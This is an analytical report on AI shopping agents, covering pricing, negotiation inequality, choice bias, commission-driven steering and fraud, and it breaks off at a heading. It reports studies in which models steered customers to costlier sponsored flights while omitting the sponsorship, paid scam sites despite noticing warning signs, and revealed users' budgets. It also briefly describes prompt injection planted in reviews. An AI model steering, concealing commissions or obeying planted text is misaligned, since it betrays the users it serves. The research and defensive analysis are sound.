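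Guo and colleagues also found that an assistant can harm some buyers while ranking the products correctly and lowering prices, a result they call the alignment paradox. Consider a buyer for whom the best product is worth £100, the middle one £80 and the cheapest £40, but who gives these values half their weight when comparing. (The prices here are invented for illustration.)

- Without AI, the buyer sees the best product at £40 and the cheapest at £15. The £60 difference in value counts as £30, which is more than the £25 difference in price. The buyer chooses the best product and comes out £60 ahead.
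- With the assistant, the buyer sees the best product at £35 and the middle one at £24. The £20 difference in value counts as only £10, which is less than the £11 difference in price. The buyer chooses the middle product and comes out £56 ahead.

An agent that made the selection itself would have picked the best product at £35, leaving the buyer £65 ahead. This supports letting agents choose rather than only recommend, provided they know what their buyers want and have no stake in the sale. Guo and colleagues assume both. The platform in their model earns commission, but this does not affect the AI's ranking.

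Lucier and colleagues reach a more favourable result about prices, under stronger assumptions. They first proved that easier search benefits consumers when prices are fixed. In a November 2026 extension, firms set their own prices. If all the remaining firms are equally good, easier search still leaves consumers at least as well off. It can also increase competition, because fewer good firms drop out.

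More informative search can harm consumers in this version even when no firm drops out. Suppose two caterers each pass a basic check 90% of the time. A caterer that passes then faces a suitable rival 90% of the time. If a more detailed check passes each of them only 50% of the time, one that passes faces a suitable rival only 50% of the time and can charge more. The buyer gets a better match but has fewer alternatives to bargain with. Lucier and colleagues show that the higher price can outweigh the better match, but they don't show how often this would happen in practice.

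This model assumes that every consumer has the same search cost, so it cannot show what happens to those without agents. The authors list uneven adoption as an open question.

### When some agents bargain better than others

In these models of search and pricing, every agent has the same ability. In a negotiation, a weaker agent could get its user a worse deal than other people get. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested this by having language models negotiate over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers estimated with GPT-4o.

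Each of nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family negotiated as both buyer and seller, against every other model and against itself. The researchers used 50 products and gave buyers five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. A negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

OpenAI's o3 performed best overall and GPT-3.5 worst. Zhu and colleagues estimated the cost of a weak agent by comparing deals in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1 with deals in which one side used GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models. Buyers with a weaker model paid about 1% to 2% more, while sellers with one received 7% to 14% less.

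The seller's model generally affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the best and worst buyers obtained average discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the average discount varied by 14.9 points depending on the seller. If this pattern holds for current models, giving every consumer an equally good agent would do little to reduce the larger advantage that a merchant gets from a strong one.

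Some agents also failed in ways that cost their principals money:

- **Exceeding the budget.** The smallest Qwen model of the nine agreed to unaffordable prices in about 12% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini.
- **Paying more than the retail price.** This happened mostly when the buyer had a generous budget. Sellers asked for the budget early on, many buyer agents revealed it, and the seller then aimed for that figure.
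- **Settling too early.** Average discounts were almost nine points smaller for buyers with the highest budgets. Part of this gap is automatic, since an agent whose budget is below the list price cannot accept the list price.
- **Failing to stop.** Some agents kept asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until they ran out of rounds.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates are a poor guide to the agents on sale in December 2026. The problem with budgets may last longer, because a price cap is the most natural limit to put in a mandate, and a seller that learns the cap knows how much it can ask for. Sellers could use personalised pricing against agent users as well as against people without agents.

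Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real people and possessions. In December 2025 the company, which develops the Claude models, ran a week-long marketplace for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent received $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

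Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every participant had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus runs, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, or about 12% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. These estimates come from completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect if Opus agents were also better at finding promising trades.

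The participants did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change the prices people paid or received.

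A group of AI company employees trading spare belongings is not a typical market, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its better model is worth having. But the participants knew the goods and, unlike ordinary shoppers, could compare the results of all four runs. If even they could not tell that their agent had done badly, experience alone is unlikely to lead consumers to leave a weak agent for a better one.

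### Is equal access to an agent enough?

Supporters of wide access have three main replies to the problem of unequal agents: free tiers, public provision and falling model prices. How well these work depends on whether the task needs only a competent agent or one that is better than the other side's.

An agent only needs to be competent to cancel an add-on. The assistants in the car-rental simulation raised timely cancellation to 97% using a compressed version of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, without any paid service from an AI company. As models of this quality become cheaper, almost everyone could have an agent that does such tasks well, and a richer person's stronger agent would do little better.

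A negotiation also depends on the other side's agent. In Project Deal, changing the seller's agent from Haiku to Opus raised the price by $2.68, and making the same change for the buyer lowered it by $2.45. These estimates imply that if both sides upgraded, the price would rise by only 23 cents. Cheaper models therefore cannot get every buyer a better price in negotiations, because sellers can use them too. They can still keep people from falling far behind, as long as the cheap model is nearly as good as the best one.

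Free tiers such as Muse's don't guarantee that free users get the same model as paying customers, or as much use of it. If a company keeps its strongest negotiator for subscribers, everyone can have an agent, but subscribers will still get better deals. The company also has to earn money from free users another way, and commissions from shops could cost those users more than a subscription would.

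A publicly funded agent could set a minimum standard without relying on commissions. Mills recommends a public-interest service with a more modest task than bargaining for people. A public agent that negotiated would need regular upgrades to keep pace with merchants' systems. A cheaper public role would be to test commercial agents on identical purchases and publish the prices they obtain. This would be useful because Project Deal suggests that users cannot judge those prices for themselves.

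How much inequality between agents matters also depends on how sellers set prices. If a shop posts one price for everyone, a basic agent that finds the offer pays the same as an expensive one. If the shop negotiates each sale or sets personal prices, a buyer with a weaker agent can pay more for the same product. Giving everyone access to a competent agent may therefore be enough for buying groceries or train tickets at posted prices, but not for haggling over a used car.

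## Mis-sales: when the agent errs or serves someone else

A low price is worth little if the product doesn't suit the buyer. An agent can cause a mis-sale by misreading what the buyer needs or inventing a fact about the product. Irrelevant details, such as a product's place on the page, can also bias its choice. And its provider can steer it towards sellers that pay commission, advertisers, or the provider's own shop.

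The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* separates the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant" from the risk of mistakes, which even a faithful agent can make. A biased agent doesn't fit neatly into either category. It isn't working for anyone else, but its mistakes all go in the same direction, so sellers can learn to exploit them.

### One travel policy, three possible faults

Suppose a woman with a heart condition asks her agent to buy insurance for a week in Spain. It buys a policy that excludes her condition, although a slightly more expensive one would have covered it. She falls ill, and a clinic charges her £600 that the insurer won't pay.

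The agent may have made a mistake. Perhaps it knew about her condition but answered "no" to the insurer's medical question, or told her that the policy covered existing illnesses when it did not. Asking her to confirm the medical answers would catch the first mistake, and making the agent quote the relevant clause would probably catch the second.

Or the agent had the facts right but chose this policy because it was at the top of the list or carried a "best-seller" label. Confirming the medical answers would not prevent this. The provider could find the bias by shuffling the list and repeating the purchase many times. It could then retrain the model or have it compare policies in random order.

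In another case, the insurer pays the provider £12 for each policy sold, and the provider has told the agent to favour that insurer. The agent is working as its provider intended, so better checking won't help. The remedy has to change how the provider earns its money or what it owes its users.

The woman sees the same policy and bill whatever the cause. An investigator with access to the agent could find the cause by repeating the purchase and changing the medical answer, the order of the list or the commission, one at a time.

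If she never mentioned her condition, it is harder to say who is at fault. Shoppers don't expect to be asked about their health when buying a T-shirt, but a competent insurance broker would ask, so an agent that buys insurance should too.

### How many bad purchases cancel the savings

If an agent saves £30 on each purchase and a bad purchase costs £600, five bad purchases in 100 cancel the £3,000 saved. The break-even rate is therefore 5%. In general, it is the saving per purchase divided by the cost of a bad purchase, so it varies greatly with what the agent is buying. The amounts in this table are illustrative.

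| Purchase | Saving | Cost of a bad purchase | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt that the buyer can return | £3 | £6 | 50% |
| Travel policy, clinic visit not covered | £30 | £600 | 5% |
| Travel policy, long hospital stay not covered | £30 | £30,000 | 0.1% |

These rates count only the extra bad purchases, because people also buy unsuitable things without help. If the woman on her own would choose an unsuitable policy 4% of the time, an agent could do so up to 9% of the time before it left her worse off on average. An agent that did so 2% of the time would be worth £42 to her, with £30 from the saving and £12 from fewer mistakes.

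An average also hides who loses. At the 5% rate, 95 buyers in 100 are £30 better off and five are £570 worse off.

The same calculation shows when approval is worthwhile. Suppose checking a purchase takes £1 worth of the buyer's time and catches half of bad purchases. Checking is then worthwhile for the £600 risk if more than one purchase in 300 is bad, but for the T-shirt only if more than one in three is bad.

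Researchers have mostly measured how well agents answer questions or choose products, which doesn't directly show how often they make bad purchases. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) tested ten models on everyday tasks in shopping, food, gaming and DIY, and checked whether relevant parts of their answers matched the web pages they had found. GPT-5 scored highest, at 56.1%. A failed task is not necessarily a bad purchase, and models have improved a great deal since then.

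### A mock shop with shuffled shelves

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of bias in agents' choices. It used a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The products came from Amazon and covered eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. An agent saw a screenshot of the page, was told to choose something suitable for a typical person, and put one product in the basket.

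Between trials, the researchers randomly varied the products' order, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly assigned labels reading "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only X remaining". Because these details were random, any consistent effect on the agent's choices came from them and not from product quality.

Each of the three main models made almost 4,000 choices, from which the researchers estimated how much each detail multiplied a product's odds of selection. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label multiplied the odds by 2.89. A product with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9, so the label would raise them to 2.89 to 9, or a 24.3% chance. The table applies the same method to other changes, with the price row calculated from the study's estimates.

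| Change to a product with a 10% chance of selection | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

A label from the shop therefore raised a product's sales far more than a 10% discount did. Position also had a large effect, though its size differed between models. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash the seller could raise it by only 17%.

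Some of these reactions are sensible, because a good rating is evidence of quality and an "Overall Pick" label might be too. Position was random in this shop, so the agent's preference for the top row was a bias. In a real shop, the top row often holds better products until sellers start paying for placement.

Telling the agents to ignore position left most of its effect in place. When Allouah and colleagues also told them to prioritise price, a 10% discount raised a product's odds of being chosen by 81% to 165%, compared with about 20% under the original instructions. Position still affected the agents' choices, and it also did so in a text-only version of the shop. A buyer who states a clear priority can therefore expect a better choice, but can't remove the position bias by asking.

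The agents did improve on easier tests, in which the products were identical except for one detail. When one product was 5% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it 37% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 failed less than 2% of the time. Some failures came with odd explanations, such as that the lower price was probably a display error.

The researchers also tested how a seller might respond. They gave GPT-4.1 one product's features, a screenshot of the shop and the sales of its rivals, and asked it to rewrite that product's title without inventing anything. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but a few had a very large one. A new title for a desk pad, which added the word "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof"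 nearer the front, raised its share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 and an insignificant 2.0 with Gemini. The desk pad itself had not changed, and we can't tell from sales figures whether the old title had obscured a good product's merits or the new one made an ordinary product look better than it was.

### What newer models changed

In a later poster, also called *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, the same team (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues) report the same pattern for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro. A sponsored label lowers a product's chances of being chosen, the platform's endorsement raises them, and the effect of position depends on the model. These models are also less capable than the best ones on sale in December 2026.

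In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They adapted a mock grocery shop from an experiment on people and had 3,600 agents each choose one product in each of six categories. Some agents saw a preselected product, some saw a cue about what other people chose, and some saw neither. Both nudges changed what the agents bought.

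Half the agents ran with reasoning off and half with it set high. More reasoning made them less likely to accept the preselected product but more likely to follow other shoppers. The first effect appeared mainly in each company's flagship model, and the second mainly in the smaller models. If cheap agents run on small models, claims of popularity may more easily influence what they buy for their users.

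Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, put a price on such claims. They showed models two closely matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Most of the detailed results come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. For headphones, GPT-4o would accept these price premiums:

- "Only a few left in stock": 1.6%
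- "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers": 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair
- "Recommended by audio experts": 19.8%
- "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against a rival with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it": 22.3%

An expert's recommendation is useful information if it's true, so paying extra for it isn't necessarily a mistake. But the two sentences about returns state the same fact, so the 22.3% premium is for wording alone. Llama-3.3-70B paid nothing extra for the wording. Claude Sonnet paid 7.6% extra for the wording and only 1.6% extra for the expert's recommendation.

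Buecheler and colleagues found a much smaller effect of position than in the mock shop. Among models that reacted strongly to price, first place was worth at most 3.2% of the price. Their models compared two nearly identical products, so price was the obvious way to decide, while the agents in the mock shop had to weigh eight different ones. Position probably matters most when products are hard to compare, as insurance policies are.

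### When a seller pays the provider

In the mock shop, agents penalised products labelled as sponsored, but they behave differently when their own provider has a stake in the sale. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a travel company's booking assistant. The company's instructions encouraged the model to favour certain airlines but did not order it to. A customer then asked the model to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other.

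Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Even when a customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the expensive one about a fifth of the time.

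Wu and colleagues also varied the commission from 1% to 20% of the price. They estimated how much each recommendation depended on the model's general leaning towards the sponsored flight, the extra cost relative to the customer's wealth, and the company's commission. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. The instruction to favour a seller seems to matter more than the size of the commission, so capping commissions might do little to reduce mis-sales.

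In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in most cases. When models did this, on average they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time and the price 21% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so a ban on lying would not have covered this behavior.

Telling the model to serve only the customer helped with many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini then recommended the sponsored flight more often, in some cases over 90% of the time. A provider that promises loyalty has to test for it, because instructing the model to be loyal may not work.

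Sponsorship affects a model's language less when the model isn't told to sell. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that models that only placed sponsored books in the conversation described them no differently from other books. Models told to persuade praised the sponsored books lavishly, described them at greater length and added caveats about their rivals.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments with 2,012 participants, in which a persuasive chatbot led many more of them to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. When participants were then offered $1 in exchange for their book, those the chatbot had persuaded were not significantly more likely to accept. Steering clearly changes what people buy, but the evidence that it leaves them worse off is stronger for a flight at twice the price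 than for a book they might enjoy.

### The argument from agency law

Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, argue that the law solved this problem long ago for human agents. An estate agent cannot properly represent both the seller, who wants a high price, and the buyer, who wants a low one. Owens and Law want AI agents to meet the same standard, which would require them to find the cheapest flight that fits the traveller's criteria instead of the one that pays the provider most.

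People delegate a decision because making it themselves would take too much time or knowledge, so they also can't easily check whether the agent decided well. An agent that takes money from the other side can then profit from bad decisions with little risk of discovery. The law therefore imposes a duty of loyalty, which forbids the conflict of interest even without proof that it did harm.

A 2014 UK Supreme Court case shows how strict this can be. A consultancy acting for the buyers of a Monte Carlo hotel had taken a €10 million fee from the seller without properly disclosing it. The court held that the money belonged to the buyers, who did not have to show that they would otherwise have got a better price. Applied to shopping agents, such a rule would take away the profit from steering even if no customer could prove a loss.

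Agency law allows conflicts of interest when the principal knows the relevant facts and consents. Many US states let one real estate agent act for both sides on that basis. The argument therefore supports a ban on secret commissions more directly than a ban on all commissions. Whether disclosed commissions are acceptable depends largely on whether users' consent is meaningful.

It also does not address error or bias. A perfectly loyal agent can still misread a medical question, which the law covers through a separate duty to take reasonable care. A customer's interest can also be hard to define. For example, the cheapest travel policy would have been wrong for the woman with the heart condition.

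Providers might object that they can't guarantee the loyalty of a system they don't fully understand. Owens and Law reply that this is a reason not to release it. A tester can also check whether commissions influence the agent without understanding the model's inner workings, by switching the commission from one seller to another and seeing whether the recommendations shift with it.

Owens and Law's example of Walmart's assistant, Sparky, is less convincing. Walmart's chief executive said that shoppers who used it spent roughly 35% more than those who didn't. People with longer shopping lists may be more likely to use an assistant, so the figure doesn't show that Sparky caused the extra spending. Sparky is also plainly Walmart's own assistant, and few customers would expect it to send them to a rival.

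### Reputation, competition and subscriptions

Opponents of a legal duty argue that disloyal agents will lose customers. That argument holds for faults that buyers notice. A user whose agent keeps ordering overpriced shirts can compare prices and leave. But if an agent buys unsuitable travel insurance for 100 people and only one makes a claim, the other 99 never find out, and may recommend the agent to their friends. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker agent got worse prices and didn't notice.

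Competition between agents helps more if people can use one to check another. When the second agent is free, a second opinion on a £600 risk costs almost nothing, but it reveals little if both agents earn commission from the same insurers. The CMA also warns that people may find it hard to switch agents if they can't transfer their data and their agent's memory of them.

Some people would rather pay for an agent directly, to avoid being sold to. With a subscription, the provider no longer needs sellers' money, but it can still take it. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT can show ads below its answers to users of its free version and of Go, its cheapest paid plan. The extra income is tempting, because a user who spends £500 a month through an agent would bring in £20 at a 4% commission, about as much as a typical subscription.

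Each way of funding an agent rewards something different.

| Source of income | What earns the provider more |
|---|---|
| Commissions that vary by seller | Choosing the seller that pays most |
| The same percentage from every seller | Choosing dearer products, and buying more |
| The same fixed fee for every purchase | Buying more often |
| The provider's own shop | Choosing its own goods |
| Advertising beside the answers | Holding the user's attention, and prompting shopping questions |
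| Subscription | Keeping the subscriber, at the lowest running cost |
| A share of the buyer's savings | Exaggerating what the buyer would otherwise have paid |

A fixed fee paid by every seller would remove most of the agent's incentive to favor one travel policy over another while keeping the agent free for consumers, but it could not easily stop the agent from having an incentive to sell insurance to someone who doesn't need any.

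### Disclosure without alternatives

Disclosure is the mildest of these remedies because it costs little and excludes nobody. A notice about commission is meant to make buyers more sceptical and encourage them to compare, but a buyer using a transacting agent may have nothing to compare. Suppose the woman with the heart condition sees one policy at £40 and the words "we may earn commission from this insurer". She cannot tell that another policy would have covered her, or that it paid no commission. She can only trust the agent or do the search herself, the work she wanted to avoid.

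Even that assumes she sees and understands the notice. Tang and Shin (2026) warn in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* that chatbots could easily be used for covert advertising. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a provider can't rely on the model to include the notice, so software outside the model would have to add it.

A chatbot's confident tone may also discourage people from looking further. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) put 117 real shopping questions to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and to Google's AI search summaries. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of answers. Gemini did so in 7% and Google's summaries in 2%. When asked the same question three times, each system called a product "best" in some answers but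 not others for between 27% and 40% of questions. A buyer who asks only once would not see this inconsistency.

Showing the alternatives works much better, at least in one test. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) followed up the flight experiment with ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and looked for requests that would help users avoid sponsored recommendations. The best short request cut the rate of these recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open-source models and to zero in the OpenAI ones. Few people will know to ask, but a rule could require providers to show the alternatives by default. For insurance, the approval screen could show the chosen policy beside the best one that pays no commission, with the difference in price and cover.

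This still needs a person to look at the screen. If the agent buys without approval, the notice arrives after the contract is made, when it can help the person complain but not decide. Disclosure could then go to the agent or an auditor instead. Agents in the mock shop penalised sponsored products, so a label that a busy person would ignore may still influence software. But they rewarded "Overall Pick" far more than they penalised "Sponsored", and a shop could get round the rule by selling its endorsement.

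### Compared with salespeople and unaided buyers

British banks mis-sold payment protection insurance to self-employed borrowers who could never have claimed on it, and later paid tens of billions of pounds in compensation. An AI agent that earned commission on such sales could do similar harm. People usually know that a bank's salesperson works for the bank, whereas a personal agent appears to work for them.

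However, AI agents are easier to test than human salespeople, because researchers can repeat the same sale many times and change only the commission. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer, and chose the sponsored airlines at random each time.

Consumers who buy without an agent also make mistakes. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that people had a stronger position bias than AI agents when choosing from randomly ordered lists. People also rarely read terms and conditions, while an agent can read every exclusion in 20 policies before it chooses. An honest agent may therefore make fewer mistakes with insurance than the consumer would. That advantage disappears if the agent's provider earns more from the policy with the exclusion.

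### One model, a million buyers

Human brokers make different mistakes from one another, but AI agents that run on the same model may make the same ones. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found that nearly all the agents it covered relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. If one model misreads a common clause about heart conditions, it may do so for every buyer with a heart condition whose agent uses that model.

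Suppose a million people each buy a travel policy, with a 1% chance of choosing an unsuitable one and losing £600. If their mistakes are independent, about 10,000 people will lose a total of £6 million, and the number of people affected will almost certainly be within a few hundred of 10,000. Now suppose they all use one model, which has a 1% chance of misreading a clause that affects everybody. The expected loss is still £6 million, but there is a 99% chance that nobody loses anything and a 1% chance that a million people lose a total of £600 million. A provider that could comfortably compensate 10,000 customers might go bankrupt compensating a million.

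Even agents that share a model differ in practice, because they have different instructions and read different pages. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4% of their displayed sources when answering the same question. Most real faults would also affect only some buyers, such as those with a particular illness.

A shared mistake is easier to find and correct. If a fault affects 1% of purchases, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The same check on human brokers would turn up bad policies too, but one broker's mistake is little evidence of what other brokers did. With a shared model, the provider can look for the same fault in its purchase logs, contact everyone affected and fix the model once. The woman in the example could learn before she leaves for Spain that her policy excludes her condition.

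This depends on someone checking. Unsuitable insurance produces no complaints until people claim, and a provider that profits from a fault has little reason to look for it. Checks also go out of date, because a test that an agent passed before an update may not reliably predict how it will choose afterwards. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version, one fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share in their otherwise unchanged mock shop, and the model's bias against the top row became a bias towards it.

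## Fraud: does an agent protect its user or expose them?

In a fraud, somebody sets out to take the buyer's money dishonestly, whereas a mis-sale leaves the buyer with the wrong product, often from a genuine seller. Some people think agents are a new target for fraud because they can pay, they read text written by strangers, and they can place an order before the user looks at a screen. Others think agents can protect users by checking a shop's address, terms and reviews before every purchase, which a person in a hurry would skip.

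An agent can protect its user from fraud by reading carefully and still expose them to it, mainly because it can pay. An agent that checks shops and makes recommendations but can't buy offers that protection with much less of the danger. For agents that can buy, the effect of wider access depends on the kind of fraud.

| Kind of fraud | What happens | Effect of more people having lawful agents |
|---|---|---|
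| Fake shops | A site takes payment and sends nothing, or adds charges for nothing | Either way: agents reach more unfamiliar shops but can check them better |
| Prompt injection | Planted text diverts an agent from its task | Raises the risk, since the attack needs an agent |
| Stolen or impersonated agents | A criminal takes over someone's agent, or passes off a bot as one | Raises the risk, unless shops can verify agents |
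| Criminals' own agents | Software helps to build fake shops or misuse stolen accounts | Roughly unchanged |

### Fake shops

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave on scam websites. (They are not the Wu and Liu who ran the flight experiment.) They rebuilt 363 reported scam sites as working copies, in 26 languages, and added 53 honest sites for comparison. In one real scam of this type from 2026, a sponsored Google result led to a shop posing as the supermarket chain ALDI, with invented trust seals and a television on wheels that the real ALDI doesn't sell.

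Each agent started on one of the sites with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental, and could take up to 60 actions. Every scam site showed a clear sign of the fraud before the last step. The rental site, for instance, required a $150 deposit sent to a private owner and stated that it would not count towards the rent. An agent that took the last step, such as paying or entering a password, counted as deceived, whatever it told the user afterwards.

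| Model | Deceived | Stopped and warned the user | Recognised the scam when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 98% |

Altogether, the scams succeeded in 492 of 2,262 attempts (22%). Several of these models, including Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, are their makers' cheaper ones. An agent built on a stronger model may do better, but a free agent may not use one.

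The agents protected users' sensitive information much better than their money. They went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. When the user's instructions contained a password or code, no agent submitted it.

In 45% of the successful scams, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before it went ahead. One noted that a site wanted 200 roubles to release a bonus of 100 roubles, and still paid. Agents that voiced a concern but continued usually cited the user's request as the reason. But an instruction to book a flat does not authorise every fee the website invents. Because an agent can notice a risk and still pay, a test has to measure what it pays. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which AI models run a business and 152 of their 576 possible suppliers are fraudulent, scores the money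 that leaves the bank account, not the number of bad offers a model refuses.

The results of this experiment count against the claim about patience. *I'm a consumer rights expert*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, advises people who shop through AI to research the retailer and distrust a sudden run of five-star reviews. After the warning sign appeared, the agent opened an "About", terms, reviews or contact page in only 13 of the 492 successful scams. When the researchers explicitly allowed two of the models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts.

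The agents did better when the researchers added one sentence to the user's request, saying that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying. In the three models that received this warning, the deception rate fell from about 25% to between 1% and 2%. Telling the agents that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

The warning also reduced completed tasks on honest sites by three percentage points. Suppose one shop in 200 is fake. Over 1,000 purchases, the warning would prevent 1.2 frauds and interrupt about 30 honest orders. If each fraud costs £100, the warning is worthwhile if each interrupted order causes less than about £4 of trouble. Most people would probably accept that trade-off for an unfamiliar shop, and an agent could skip the check at shops its user already knows.

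*ScamWorld* has no human comparison, so it can't show whether the agents did better or worse than the people they would shop for. The sites may also have been easier to judge than real ones, because the researchers had to add the warning sign themselves to about half of them. Outside the study, a fake shop may look fine until the parcel fails to arrive.

### Why bargain hunting leads to fake shops

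The experiment began with the agent already on the scam site. How often an agent reaches such a site depends on how it searches, and an agent that prefers low prices is more likely to reach one.

In the earlier search example, honest shops charged between £100 and £200. A person searching by hand took the first price below £140, while an agent kept searching for one below £110. Suppose one shop in 200 is fake and charges £105. It can offer any price because it will never send the goods. The agent looks at more shops before it finds an honest price it will accept, so it is more likely to meet the fake one.

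| Buyer | Share of fake shops the buyer refuses | Purchases that end at a fake shop |
|---|---|---|
| Person | None | 1.2% |
| Person | Half | 0.6% |
| Agent | None | 4.8% |
| Agent | 78%, the average in *ScamWorld* | 1.1% |
| Agent | 99%, roughly the rate after the warning | 0.05% |

In this example, an agent that refuses 78% of fake shops is therefore hardly safer than a person who can't recognise any. With the warning, it is far safer than either person. An agent that bought only from established shops would avoid most of the problem but miss cheap offers from small, honest sellers.

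### Pages that manipulate, and pages that give orders

A genuine shop can also take money dishonestly. Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, tested seven manipulative designs in a mock shop. Four were pop-ups and banners. The other three redirected a link, added an extra item such as a donation to the basket, or raised the total to 120% of the correct amount. Each of five models attempted 45 shopping tasks under every design, once with a brief warning and once with detailed safety rules, or 630 attempts per model.

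GPT-5.1 mostly ignored the pop-ups and banners, but it consistently missed the redirected links and inflated totals. With only the brief warning, it completed 59% of the purchases with an inflated total, more than any other model. It missed the overcharge even when the rules told it to check that the item prices, shipping and tax added up. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more careful. Providers can already catch inflated totals with a few lines of ordinary software that add up the bill and block the payment if the total is wrong.

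Some evidence suggests that software protects real people from a related trick, in which sellers reveal fees late in the checkout. Huang and Xiao cite a randomised experiment in a real marketplace where a tool that showed buyers the full price eliminated most of the resulting overcharge.

Unlike these designs, prompt injection targets the software rather than the person. Someone who saw a product review containing instructions for AI systems would find it odd and scroll past, but an agent might follow them. Outsiders can put such text in reviews or listings on an honest shop's page, so checking the shop doesn't necessarily help. Shi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this kind of text led agents to leak sensitive information, and report that safety prompts and guardrails had limited success on some types of task.

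Wider use of agents makes these attacks more profitable. Suppose an attack costs £500 to prepare, fools one agent in 100 and takes £50 each time. It needs 1,000 visits from agents to break even. On a page with 100,000 visits, it would lose money if 0.3% of those visits came from agents but make a profit if 2.5% did. The British retailer John Lewis reported that the share of its searches coming from AI agents rose from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026).

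So each new user slightly raises the risk for other users, whereas in the price competition described earlier, other people's agents lowered prices for everyone. People without an agent are largely safe from prompt injection.

### Stolen and impersonated agents

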